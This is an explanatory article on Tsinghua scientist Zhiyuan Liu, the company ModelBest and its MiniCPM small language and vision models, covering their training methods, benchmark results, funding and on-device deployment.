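# Zhiyuan Liu, ModelBest and the MiniCPM small models

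## Zhiyuan Liu, ModelBest and the case for small models

Zhiyuan Liu is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Liu is also co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that builds language models small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a car's own computer. ModelBest and OpenBMB, an open-source community, publish these models under the name MiniCPM. The first MiniCPM appeared in February 2024 and handled only text. The family now includes models that also process images, video and sound.

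Liu and colleagues hold that capability per parameter grows exponentially among the best open models, a claim they call the densing law. ModelBest uses this claim to sell its products, so MiniCPM is a research programme and a business as well as evidence for the law.

### The laboratory, the company and the community

ModelBest came out of Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory in August 2022, according to *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx (智东西). Its chairman and chief executive, Li Dahai, had been a partner and chief technology officer at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Liu kept the university post. The Zhidx article lists Liu as a professor, while Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, about a November 2025 paper, lists Liu as an associate professor.

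Roughly, the laboratory supplies research and researchers, the company supplies engineers, money and customers, and OpenBMB is the name under which they release the models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in an article on MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, describes OpenBMB as a lab that the Tsinghua group and ModelBest founded jointly. The three overlap. The first MiniCPM paper lists 25 authors, 13 affiliated with Tsinghua and 12 with ModelBest. ModelBest also announced on its website that the company, OpenBMB and the laboratory had jointly decided to make the models free for commercial use.

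Liu's documented role in all of this is more modest than press coverage tends to suggest. That first paper, *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu et al., 2024), has an unusually detailed note on who did what. Shengding Hu led the project, took part in every aspect of it and wrote the paper. Yuge Tu ran the scaling experiments with Hu, and Chaoqun He handled the evaluation. Chongyi Wang and Yuan Yao developed MiniCPM-V, the vision model. Liu, Xu Han and Ning Ding gave guidance on training, and Liu and four others, including Li, provided essential resources. Liu is also one of three corresponding authors, alongside Han and the senior professor Maosong Sun.

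The densing law paper has a similar author list, with Chaojun Xiao, a postdoctoral researcher, as first author and Han, Liu and Sun again as corresponding authors. So Liu looks like a senior scientist who helped set the direction and secured the resources, while younger colleagues designed and trained the models.

Liu also owns 6.79% of ModelBest and Li owns 5.92%, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing, as reported in 中国基金报 (China Fund News)'s *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). The largest shareholder, a Beijing partnership, has 16.45%, and no shareholder controls the company. At the reported valuation of 20 billion yuan, Liu's share would be worth about 1.36 billion yuan. Liu, the densing law's best-known advocate, therefore gains if investors believe it, though this doesn't make the law false.

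### What the models consist of

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The computation depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes little by little to improve the predictions. MiniCPM-2B, the first of the series, has 2.4 billion (2.4B) parameters in its main body and another 0.3B in the table that turns tokens into numbers.

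The main training, on ordinary text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A shorter round of training on questions with good answers turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers compare the resulting models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

At the usual 16 bits each, the 2.7B parameters of MiniCPM-2B take up about 5.4 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a phone that also has to run other programs. The standard remedy is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but introduces some rounding error. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 1.35 gigabytes. OpenBMB offers quantized versions of its recent models, and in one line, BitCPM4, each parameter can take only three values.

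Parameters also take computation, which designers can reduce by using only some of them for each token. In MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B, an April 2024 model, each layer contains eight parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The model stores 13.6B parameters, excluding the token table, but computes with only about 4B of them, called active parameters, at each step. The number of active parameters largely determines how fast a model runs, while the total number determines how much memory the device needs.

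All the main MiniCPM models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run or modify the model. At least the recent licenses are permissive. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*, the download page for a September 2026 model, lists Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Openness had a drawback in 2024, when a US student team copied one of the vision models. An on-device model, which the project calls "end-side" in English, runs on the user's hardware and not in a data center.

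The table below gives the main releases. Dates for the text models up to May 2026 come from the changelog in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM*, the project's GitHub page. The September 2026 date comes from 可's *面壁智能开源 MiniCPM5-2B* (2026), a notice in the newspaper National Business Daily. The last date is approximate. Artificial Analysis published test results for the model on 2 December 2026, and 新浪科技's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), on the news portal Sina, still reported the release as new on 4 December.

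| Released | Model | Takes in | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | MiniCPM-2B | text | 2.7B | all |
| 11 April 2024 | MiniCPM-1B | text | 1.4B | all |
| 11 April 2024 | MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | text | 13.6B | about 4B |
| mid-2024 | MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | text, images | 8B | all |
| mid-2024 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | text, images, video | 8B | all |
| 5 September 2024 | MiniCPM3-4B | text | 4B | all |
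| 6 June 2025 | MiniCPM4 | text | 8B and 0.5B | all |
| 5 September 2025 | MiniCPM4.1 | text | 8B | all |
| 11 February 2026 | MiniCPM-SALA | text | 9B | all |
| 19 May 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B | text | 1B | all |
| 8 September 2026 | MiniCPM5-2B | text | 2B | all |
| early December 2026 | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | text | 15B | 2.77B |

The model in the last row, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, needs about as much compute as the first MiniCPM but stores more than five times as many parameters, which take up about 7.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits. The vision models have grown further. OpenBMB now lists MiniCPM-V-4.7-35B-A3B, which has 35B parameters in total and, going by its name, 3B active. At 4 bits it takes up 17.5 gigabytes, too much for most phones but not for a good laptop. Whether the family still consists of small models therefore depends on whether one counts total or active parameters, and so do claims about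 capability per parameter.

### Why a company would bet on small models

At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Liu gave a talk whose Chinese title translates as "Moore's law for the age of large models: entering a more efficient era". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Building the biggest computer of a given year never gave a company a lasting lead, because smaller, cheaper machines kept matching its power. If language models follow the same pattern, as Liu's comparison suggests, developers should compete on how quickly they can fit the same capability into smaller models. ModelBest presents this idea on its website under the slogan "Efficiency First".

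Hu and colleagues make the more practical case for small models. Experiments on the largest models cost more than most companies and research groups can pay, and ModelBest was too small to outspend the leaders. It could, however, run many cheap experiments on tiny models and apply the lessons to larger ones, much as aircraft designers test a scale model in a wind tunnel. Hu and colleagues also note that a model is trained only once but uses computation every time it answers. In one of their tests, a 0.036B model trained for much longer than usual matched a 0.17B model. It took about four times as much computation to train but only about a fifth as much for each use, which is an attractive trade for a model that millions of phones will run all day.

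According to the Tsinghua account, chips are also improving while models get denser, and the two gains multiply, so a device of fixed size and price can run better and better models.

郑's *面壁智能启动IPO辅导*, an August 2026 analysis on the financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the usual reasons a phone maker or a driver would want a model that runs on the device. As AI moves from a separate chat application into the phone's search, camera and voice assistant, the number of requests rises steeply. Sending each one to a data center costs the manufacturer money and makes the user wait. It also sends private material off the phone, and it fails where the network is weak. A model on the device avoids these problems. At a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, ModelBest demonstrated a guide robot that answered visitors' questions entirely offline and a patrol system that kept its sensitive data on the machine,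 according to *WAIC 2026* (2026), a report by the car industry news service Gasgoo.

### The case against

The obvious objection, which appears in the same Wallstreetcn analysis, is that phone makers are settling on using the local model for simple requests and the cloud for complex ones. If that holds, large models keep the work people pay most for, and the small model becomes a useful but cheap component.

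ModelBest's own research supports this. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found that their small models lagged larger ones more on a test of logical reasoning than on tests of knowledge, and suggested that reasoning may depend more on size. The newer models reason far better, but they do it by writing at length before they answer, which is awkward on a phone. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 84,000 output tokens per task for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B on its test suite, and OpenBMB's servers took 10.2 minutes per task. ModelBest reported 6 to 8 tokens per second on a phone for its 8B vision model of 2024. Even at four times the higher rate, a phone would need about three quarters of an hour per task and would drain its battery throughout. This suggests that hard tasks like these will stay in the data center for a while, but most everyday requests are much shorter, so it doesn't rule out running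 models on phones.

A second objection is that customers such as phone makers can train small models themselves, because these models are cheap to train. Xiaomi, for example, has been putting more into its own series, MiMo. Li Dahai responds that independent developers will supply 70% of the on-device market, as Li believes happened with self-driving systems for cars. Li is arguing by analogy and has an obvious interest in being right.

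The densing law both supports and weakens ModelBest's case. If the best open models really need half as many parameters every three and a half months for the same performance, any lead ModelBest gains will be out of date within three to six months, and developers of large models can use the same techniques to improve theirs. The company has not always kept to small models. Around the time of Meta's Llama 3, it released Eurux-8x22B, which has 39B active parameters and is too large to run on a phone.

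The disagreement is about how much of what people want from AI a phone-sized model can do well enough, and whether an outside supplier or the phone maker will provide the model. Better models affect the answer to the first question but do little to settle the second.

### Funding, customers and downloads

Investors have backed ModelBest so far. Zhihu, Li's former employer, led the first round, and the model developer Zhipu AI joined it, according to 杨's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026), on the news site DoNews. Later backers include Huawei's investment arm Hubble, a Beijing state fund for AI and China Telecom. Chinese outlets report that the company raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. On 11 August 2026 it registered with the Beijing securities regulator to prepare for a listing on a mainland exchange. A person close to the company told the business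 magazine Caixin that it planned to list before the end of the year, according to 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026). None of these reports gives revenue or profit, which would be better evidence than the valuation of whether the company's bet is working.

ModelBest's publicly known customers are mostly carmakers. Its in-car assistant, SuperMate, ships in the Changan Mazda EZ-60 and the Geely Galaxy M9. Gasgoo reported in July 2026 that MiniCPM models would come pre-installed on several Samsung flagship devices, and by August the Wallstreetcn analysis described MiniCPM as part of the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones. The Samsung deal is the most important of these, since Samsung could presumably build or buy an alternative.

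Download figures come from the company or from articles that name no source, and they don't agree. ModelBest claimed more than 38 million downloads across GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. On 12 August, China Fund News reported 43 million, while Zhidx (智东西) still reported 38 million. By September, Zhidx was reporting 50 million "as of August" in *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026). Even an exact count would need careful interpretation, because one developer's automated system can download the same model hundreds of times, and a phone that comes with the model installed adds nothing to the total.

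## How the MiniCPM text models were trained and how they compare with larger ones

Before a training run, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text used in each step. Bad settings can waste an expensive run. For the first MiniCPM, Hu and colleagues, with Liu as a senior author, searched for good settings on models more than 250 times smaller than the 2.4B model they later released.

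### Trials on tiny models

The search models had 0.009B parameters and trained on only ten tokens per parameter. The best settings for such a small model are normally wrong for a large one. To make the settings carry over, Hu and colleagues used Tensor Programs, a published set of rules for rescaling a network as it grows. If the network becomes four times as wide, for example, the learning rate of its main weight matrices drops to a quarter. With these rules, the best base learning rate stayed near 0.01 for models from 0.04B to 0.5B, and a simpler check at 2.1B gave the same result.

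The best batch size does change. It grows as the loss falls, the loss being a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. From runs with three model sizes and six batch sizes, Hu and colleagues fitted this rule, where L is the loss:

```
batch size in tokens = 1.21 × 10^9 / L^6.24
```

For a loss of 2.5, the rule gives a batch size of about 4 million tokens, and the 2.4B model used 3.93 million. The rule depends on the final loss, which is unknown until training ends, so Hu and colleagues suggest estimating it from preliminary experiments.

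### The Warmup-Stable-Decay schedule

Most developers at the time lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, from a peak near the start of training to a minimum. In tests on a 0.036B model, this worked best when the curve reached its minimum at the last step. A developer therefore has to fix the length of training in advance, and trying a different length means starting again.

Hu and colleagues replaced the curve with three stages, which they call Warmup-Stable-Decay (WSD). At step s, the learning rate is:

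```
(s / W) · η       while s < W        (warmup)
η                 while W < s < T    (stable)
f(s − T) · η      while T < s < S    (decay)
```

Here η is the peak learning rate, and W, T and S are the steps at which the three stages end. The function f falls from 1 towards 0, and for MiniCPM it halves the learning rate every 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens.

The loss falls slowly during the stable stage and drops sharply during the decay, ending at or slightly below the loss from a cosine schedule. The developer can save a copy of the model before the decay and later continue training from it at the high learning rate, so one long run can produce finished models of many training lengths.

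To find out how long the decay has to be, Hu and colleagues took copies of the 0.036B model after 40, 60 and 80 training tokens per parameter and tried decays of different lengths. A decay lasting 10% of the total tokens was enough for the best results, but 2.5% was not.

Measurements on other models suggest why a short decay can work. At the high learning rate, the parameters move a lot but the loss barely improves. Once the rate falls, successive steps mostly point in similar directions and the model approaches a minimum. The process resembles a ball bouncing between the walls of a valley as it moves slowly along it. The ball takes a long time to travel along the valley but settles to the floor quickly. The 10% figure comes from experiments on one tiny model, and no theory predicts it. MiniCPM roughly followed it, with about 1 trillion tokens in the stable stage and 0.1 trillion in the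 decay.

### How much text a small model can absorb

WSD also made it cheaper to study how loss depends on model size and data. Hu and colleagues trained six models from 0.04B to 2B and decayed each at six points, so six long runs gave 36 results. They fitted the results with a formula of the same form as the one in the Chinchilla study, an influential 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

```
L(N, D) = C_N · N^(−α) + C_D · D^(−β) + L_0
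```

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to limited model size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and L_0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. On average, the fit gave α = 0.29 and β = 0.23.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed budget C, one can substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and find the N that gives the lowest loss. The best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is about 0.1 here, so ten times the compute raises the ratio by about a quarter. Across their experiments, Hu and colleagues found an average best ratio of 192 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla study.

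For a model with 2.4B parameters, the Chinchilla ratio gives 48 billion tokens and the MiniCPM ratio about 460 billion. The actual model used 1.1 trillion, or about 458 per parameter. The higher figure doesn't contradict either ratio, because both minimise only training compute and leave out the compute needed to run the model.

The 0.036B model that matched a 0.17B one is an extreme case. Its fourfold training compute corresponds to roughly 120 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. Small models can evidently keep improving well past the Chinchilla ratio, though each further gain takes more compute.

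The figure of 192 is much less certain. The models in the fit had seen between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter, so 192 lies far outside the measured range. Hu and colleagues also made a rough estimate of about 70 to 100 from the published loss curves of Meta's Llama 2. This is well above 20 but only a third to a half of 192. They did not train a large model to check the law.

### Instruction data in the decay stage

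Because loss dropped sharply during the decay, Hu and colleagues saved their best training data for that stage. During the stable stage, MiniCPM trained on ordinary text and code, mostly from open datasets. For the decay, they mixed in questions with good answers, including school exercises and programming puzzles. Developers usually keep such data for the instruction tuning that follows.

They tested this by putting two copies of an unfinished 2.4B model through the decay, one with ordinary data only and one with the richer mixture. Both then had the same instruction tuning on 4 billion tokens. The table also includes Mistral-7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, for comparison.

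| Test | Ordinary decay | Mixed decay | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, English) | 44.6 | 50.9 | 62.7 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, Chinese) | 40.0 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, Chinese) | 41.5 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.7 | 42.3 | 33.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.7 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 24.4 | 30.3 | 45.2 |
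| Mean | 30.1 | 37.6 | 37.5 |

More instruction tuning afterwards doesn't have the same effect. For the 1.2B model, doubling it from 6 to 12 billion tokens left MMLU at 47.9, while the mixed decay raised MMLU to 49.6 but lowered GSM8K from 34.2 to 31.8. The mixture also contained better ordinary text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the instruction data.

With an ordinary decay, the 2.4B model scores seven points below Mistral-7B on average, and the mixed decay closes that gap. So when a finished MiniCPM outscores another developer's base model, part of the difference may come from exam-like training material, which the developer of a larger model could also use. Training on this material is still a good way to make a small model more useful.

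### Does a 2.4B model match a 7B one?

Hu and colleagues claimed that MiniCPM-2.4B was on par with models of 7B to 13B parameters. The table below groups their results on 11 tests and also includes Google's Gemma-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, which is about the same size as MiniCPM.

| Tests | MiniCPM-2.4B | Phi-2 | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics (4) | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.7 | 35.5 |
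| English knowledge, common sense and logic (5) | 62.4 | 65.3 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| All English-language tests (9) | 52.6 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Chinese knowledge (2) | 51.1 | 23.8 | 44.5 | 43.4 |
| All tests (11) | 52.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 52.2 |

MiniCPM ranks first of the four models overall, but falls to third, behind Gemma-7B and Phi-2, if the two Chinese tests are excluded. Its lead over Mistral-7B in English comes entirely from code and mathematics, for which the decay mixture included special material. Mistral-7B scores higher on MMLU (62.7 to 53.5) and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.4 to 68.3).

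The 2.4B MiniCPM model was at least as good as Mistral-7B at short programming tasks, arithmetic and Chinese, but worse at general knowledge in English. It did better against Llama2-13B, beating it on eight of the 11 tests.

Hu and colleagues also compared chat models, which is fairer because all of them had instruction tuning. A version of MiniCPM further tuned on human preferences averaged 51.6, against 50.9 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but scored slightly lower on the English-language tests, at 52.3 to 52.8. MiniCPM roughly matched a model nearly three times its size, but its overall lead was much smaller than its three-point lead over the base Mistral model.

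### MiniCPM4 and MiniCPM5

MiniCPM4, released in June 2025, had 8B parameters in its main version. Its technical report, *MiniCPM4: Ultra-Efficient LLMs on End Devices*, was about running such models efficiently on users' own hardware. MiniCPM5 began in 2026 with much smaller models of 1B and 2B parameters.

MiniCPM5-2B still goes through a stable stage and a decay, but much more training follows. Instruction tuning used about 6 billion tokens in 2024. According to OpenBMB's download page, it used 400 billion for MiniCPM5-2B, with examples that showed long chains of reasoning. That is slightly more than the model's entire training would use at the 192-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters. OpenBMB then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to produce 16 specialist models, and trained the released model to imitate them. These last two steps added about 11 points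 on reasoning and general tests and 7 on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

OpenBMB compared MiniCPM5-2B with other open models on 34 tests. It averaged 53.9, while the best of the larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 51.1. MiniCPM5-2B won on 20 tests and lost on 14. It won all five code reasoning tests, all three search tests and all three tool-use tests, but lost all five on general knowledge and three of four on long documents. The trade publication eWeek, in *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests*, also advised caution on knowledge and long documents. The 2024 results were similar, with strong scores on code and weak ones on knowledge.

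OpenBMB ran most of these tests itself and took some scores from Artificial Analysis. On the six tests where both models' scores come from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-2B won two and lost four, with nearly equal averages of 32.3 and 32.8. On the other 28 tests, it won 18 and lost 10. Six tests are too few to show that OpenBMB's own runs favoured its model, and three of the six cover knowledge or long documents, where the model is weak anyway. But the results suggest that its overall lead is fragile.

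### Outside scores

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-2B a 15 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. That was the highest score of any open model with fewer than 4B total parameters. Granite 4.2 3B scored 11, Qwen3.5-4B an estimated 14 and Qwen3.5-9B an estimated 15. The tie with Qwen3.5-9B, a model roughly four times its size, is better evidence for the parity claim than anything in OpenBMB's own table because it comes from an outside tester.

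The index gives some credit for declining to answer, though, which is good in an assistant but doesn't show factual knowledge. One of its tests, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and penalises wrong answers. MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right, half as many as Qwen3.5-9B. It still scored −12, far above the larger model's −53, because the larger model guessed so often.

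Scores also depend on the version of the index. The same September article gives MiniCPM5-2B a 23 on version 4.1.1 and a 15 on version 4.2, because the tests and their weights had changed. One new test, GDP.pdf, consists of questions about long professional documents, and MiniCPM5-2B passed 1% of its tasks. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. The table therefore pairs each MiniCPM score with that of the leading closed model on the same main version.

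| Index version | MiniCPM model | Score | Leading closed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | MiniCPM5-2B | 23 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| 5 | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 11 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The dates establish which version each score uses. Artificial Analysis moved all its published scores to version 4.1.1 in August 2026 and published its article on Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, before version 4.2. Version 5 came out in late October, before both scores in the second row.

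The 1B model's results are more mixed. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 17.9 on an older version of its index, ahead of Qwen3.5-2B, a model twice its size, at 16.3. *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a later comparison page from Artificial Analysis, lists its reasoning mode at 9 on version 4.3.2. On the slightly older version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 53.

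The 15B model's lower score in the table doesn't mean it is worse than the 2B model, because the tests changed between versions. In version 5, Artificial Analysis added new tests of coding and scientific research and removed GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which the 2B model had done well for its size. On either version, the MiniCPM5 models compete with open models a few times their size but score far below the best closed models.

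### Two meanings of "small"

Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, the December 2026 model, scored 11 on the index, the highest of any open model with fewer than 4B active parameters. The 2B model's record was for models with fewer than 4B *total* parameters.

The 2B model mainly saves memory, while the 15B model mainly saves computation because only 2.77B of its parameters are active. Artificial Analysis compared the 15B model with Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which scored 6, and noted that the 15B model had 91% fewer active parameters. The difference in total parameters is smaller, since the 15B model has half as many.

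In 2024, Hu and colleagues built MiniCPM-MoE by copying blocks of the 2.4B model eight times and training the result on roughly half a trillion more tokens. MMLU rose from 53.5 to 58.9 and GSM8K from 53.8 to 61.6, though the extra training must account for some of the gain. They described the model as on par with Llama2-34B, which still led on MMLU and logical reasoning. Llama2-34B is more than eight times the size of MiniCPM-MoE by active parameters, but only two and a half times by total parameters.

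On a phone, the total can matter more. The 2.4B model took up 2 gigabytes after quantization and produced 18 tokens per second on an iPhone 15 Pro. The 15B model would take up 7.5 gigabytes, nearly all of that phone's memory.

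## The MiniCPM-V vision models and the Llama3-V copying case

A vision model first turns each picture into tokens. A detailed picture can easily produce ten thousand of them, which a phone would take a long time to process before it could start generating text. The MiniCPM-V models therefore compress pictures heavily, with the aim of keeping small print legible.

*MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first three models, which OpenBMB released between February and May 2024. Yuan Yao led the project, and Liu is a co-author. The paper claims that the third model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, runs on a phone and performs at the level of GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images.

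### From image to tokens

The first part of the model is SigLIP, a vision encoder with about 0.4B parameters. It works on squares of 448 × 448 pixels and divides each into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens per square.

Shrinking a whole page to one such square would blur the text, so Yao and colleagues cut large images into slices. The method comes from LLaVA-UHD, an earlier system that Yao and Liu also worked on. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, the number of slices is the area of the image divided by the area of one square, rounded up:

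```
N = ⌈ (W × H) / (448 × 448) ⌉
```

The slices should also be roughly square, to match what the encoder saw in training. For each arrangement of m columns and n rows with m × n = N, the program computes a score and picks the arrangement with the highest one:

```
S(m, n) = −| log( (W / m) / (H / n) ) |
```

A square slice scores 0 and a long strip scores well below 0. If N is prime, such as 7, strips are the only option, so the program also tries N − 1 and N + 1.

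An image of 1344 × 1344 pixels has nine times the area of one square, so N is 9. Three columns by three rows gives square slices and a score of 0, while two columns by four rows gives slices of 672 × 336 and a score of −0.69. The program chooses three by three and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image, which helps the model work out how the slices fit together. The nine slices and the copy take 1,024 tokens each, or 10,240 in total.

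A compression layer then reduces each piece from 1,024 tokens to 96. Each of the layer's 96 learned queries takes a weighted average of the 1,024 tokens, with more weight on those relevant to that query. The language model therefore receives 960 tokens for this image, plus a few markers that show where each slice belongs. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, a rival of the same size, uses between 1,728 and 2,880 tokens per image.

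The model accepts at most nine slices, or 1.8 million pixels, so a 12-megapixel phone photo keeps only about 15% of its pixels. Yao and colleagues judged that more slices would add little relative to the computation they require.

### Three phases of training

The first phase, pre-training, connects the encoder to the language model using captioned images. Yao and colleagues first trained only the compression layer, on 200 million image-text pairs at a low resolution. They then trained only the encoder, on another 200 million pairs at 448 × 448. Finally, they trained both parts on sliced images, many of which contained text. They kept the language model fixed throughout, because web captions are often badly written and could have damaged it.

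In the second phase, supervised fine-tuning, they trained all the parameters on questions about images paired with good answers, starting with short answers and moving to longer ones. They also added 90,000 examples in 36 languages, less than 0.5% of the data for this phase. In a test on nine languages, this raised every score by more than 25 points, and the Japanese score rose from 13.8 to 88.0. The language model could evidently already handle these languages and needed only a little training to use them to discuss images.

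Part of the fine-tuning data came from larger models, including the GPT-4 family that the small model was supposed to match. Yao and colleagues say that humans or strong models such as GPT-4 annotated the data, and two of the datasets have "GPT4V" in their names.

The third phase deals with hallucination, which here means describing things that aren't in the picture. The method, RLAIF-V, has these steps:

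1. The model writes ten different answers to the same question about an image.
2. Llama-3 8B splits each answer into single claims, such as "the man is holding a cup".
3. An open vision model, LLaVA-NeXT-Yi 34B, checks each claim as a yes/no question.
4. Each answer loses one point for every claim that fails.
5. Random pairs of answers with different scores become training examples, and the model learns to prefer the better answer in each pair.

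The third phase required only 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images. It reduced the share of answers with an invented object on the Object HalBench test from 13.1% to 10.3%. GPT-4V's share was 13.6%, so most of the model's lead on this measure came from the third phase.

The scoring counts errors but not correct claims, so a model could improve its score by saying less. This doesn't seem to have happened to a harmful degree, since the score on LLaVA Bench, a test of conversation about images, rose from 85.4 to 86.7.

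### Was it at GPT-4V level?

The table compares the finished model, which has 8.5B parameters, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4V.

| Test | MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass (average of 11 tests) | 65.1 | 63.5 |
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 45.8 | 53.8 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 63.5 | 63.0 |
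| LLaVA Bench (conversation) | 86.7 | 93.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 725 | 645 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| Object HalBench (% of answers with an invented object, lower is better) | 10.3 | 13.6 |

The claim holds on average, but results vary widely between benchmarks. The eight-point gap on MMMU is consistent with the MiniCPM text models, which are also weaker on knowledge than on other skills. The results on DocVQA and TextVQA are also a little disappointing, because the fine-tuning data included material from both.

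OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's size, so we can't tell from this comparison how much smaller the MiniCPM model is. Comparisons with open models are more useful. On OpenCompass, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 matched Cambrian-34B, a model four times its size that scored 64.9. Cambrian-34B was still ahead on MMMU, with 50.4.

MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 used Meta's Llama 3 8B as its language model, rather than a MiniCPM model. The two earlier vision models used MiniCPM-2B and scored 47.5 and 54.5 on OpenCompass. Switching to a larger and better language model must explain some of the jump to 65.1, but not all of it, since Bunny-Llama-3-8B uses the same language model and scored only 54.3. The gap of about 11 points between the two presumably comes from the slicing, the data and the training.

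### Trials on a phone

At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs 16 to 17 gigabytes of memory, while a good phone of the time had 12 to 16 in total. Quantization to 4 bits reduced the requirement to about 5 gigabytes. On a Xiaomi 14 Pro, the quantized model still took 64.2 seconds to process its input and then generated 1.3 tokens per second, which Yao and colleagues call "far from acceptable".

They then made four changes:

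- **Loading order.** The phone had been holding the encoder and the language model in memory together and constantly swapping data in and out. Loading them one after the other cut the image processing time from 45.2 to 31.5 seconds.
- **Compilation.** Compiling the program on the phone itself cut the delay before the first word from 50.5 to 17.0 seconds and raised the writing speed to 3.2 tokens per second.
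- **Configuration.** An automatic search for the best settings, such as how to divide the work among the processor's cores, raised the speed to 8.2 tokens per second.
- **A special chip.** Moving the encoder to the phone's AI chip cut the encoder's own time from 3.7 to 1.3 seconds.

At the final speed, the model writes a 100-token answer in about 12 seconds, down from 77. That is faster than most people read. The longest remaining step was the language model's processing of the image and text tokens, so ten times as many image tokens would have made the wait much longer. Yao and colleagues admit that the speed was "still far from good enough" and that battery capacity could limit use.

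### The version in *Nature Communications*

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the paper in July 2025, under the title *Efficient GPT-4V level multimodal large language model for deployment on edge devices*. The revision adds a trial on Nvidia's small Jetson AGX Orin computer and measurements of how much computation and memory slicing saves. The journal also published the reviewers' reports.

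Yao and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by training the model on a tenth of the data, about 70 million samples, and then removing one part at a time.

| Version | OpenCompass 2.0 | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.1 | 697 | 65.4 |
| Images shrunk to 448 × 448 | 48.5 | 580 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary two-stage training | 50.1 | 549 | 57.6 |

Slicing matters most overall and for charts. For reading text on OCRBench, the order of training matters more than the resolution.

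The revised paper also discloses that a small part of the training data was licensed from a commercial provider and can't be shared, so outsiders can run the model but can't repeat its training exactly. The paper still compares the model with the November 2023 version of GPT-4V, which was 20 months old when the revision appeared.

### MiniCPM-V 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

By 2025 the target was GPT-4o, OpenAI's next major model. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenCompass average of 77.0 for its 8B model, against 75.4 for GPT-4o and 76.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which is nine times as large. This version of OpenCompass averages eight tests instead of 11, so the 77.0 isn't comparable with the 65.1 of 2024.

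MiniCPM-V 4.5 reasoned at length before answering on five of the eight tests, while GPT-4o answered directly. This accounts for some of its lead, but probably not all of it, because a version trained only for short reasoning scored 76.0. The model also overtook GPT-4o on DocVQA, by 94.7 to 93.0. It still trailed on MMMU (67.7 to 72.9) and on Video-MME, a test of video understanding (67.9 to 71.9 without subtitles).

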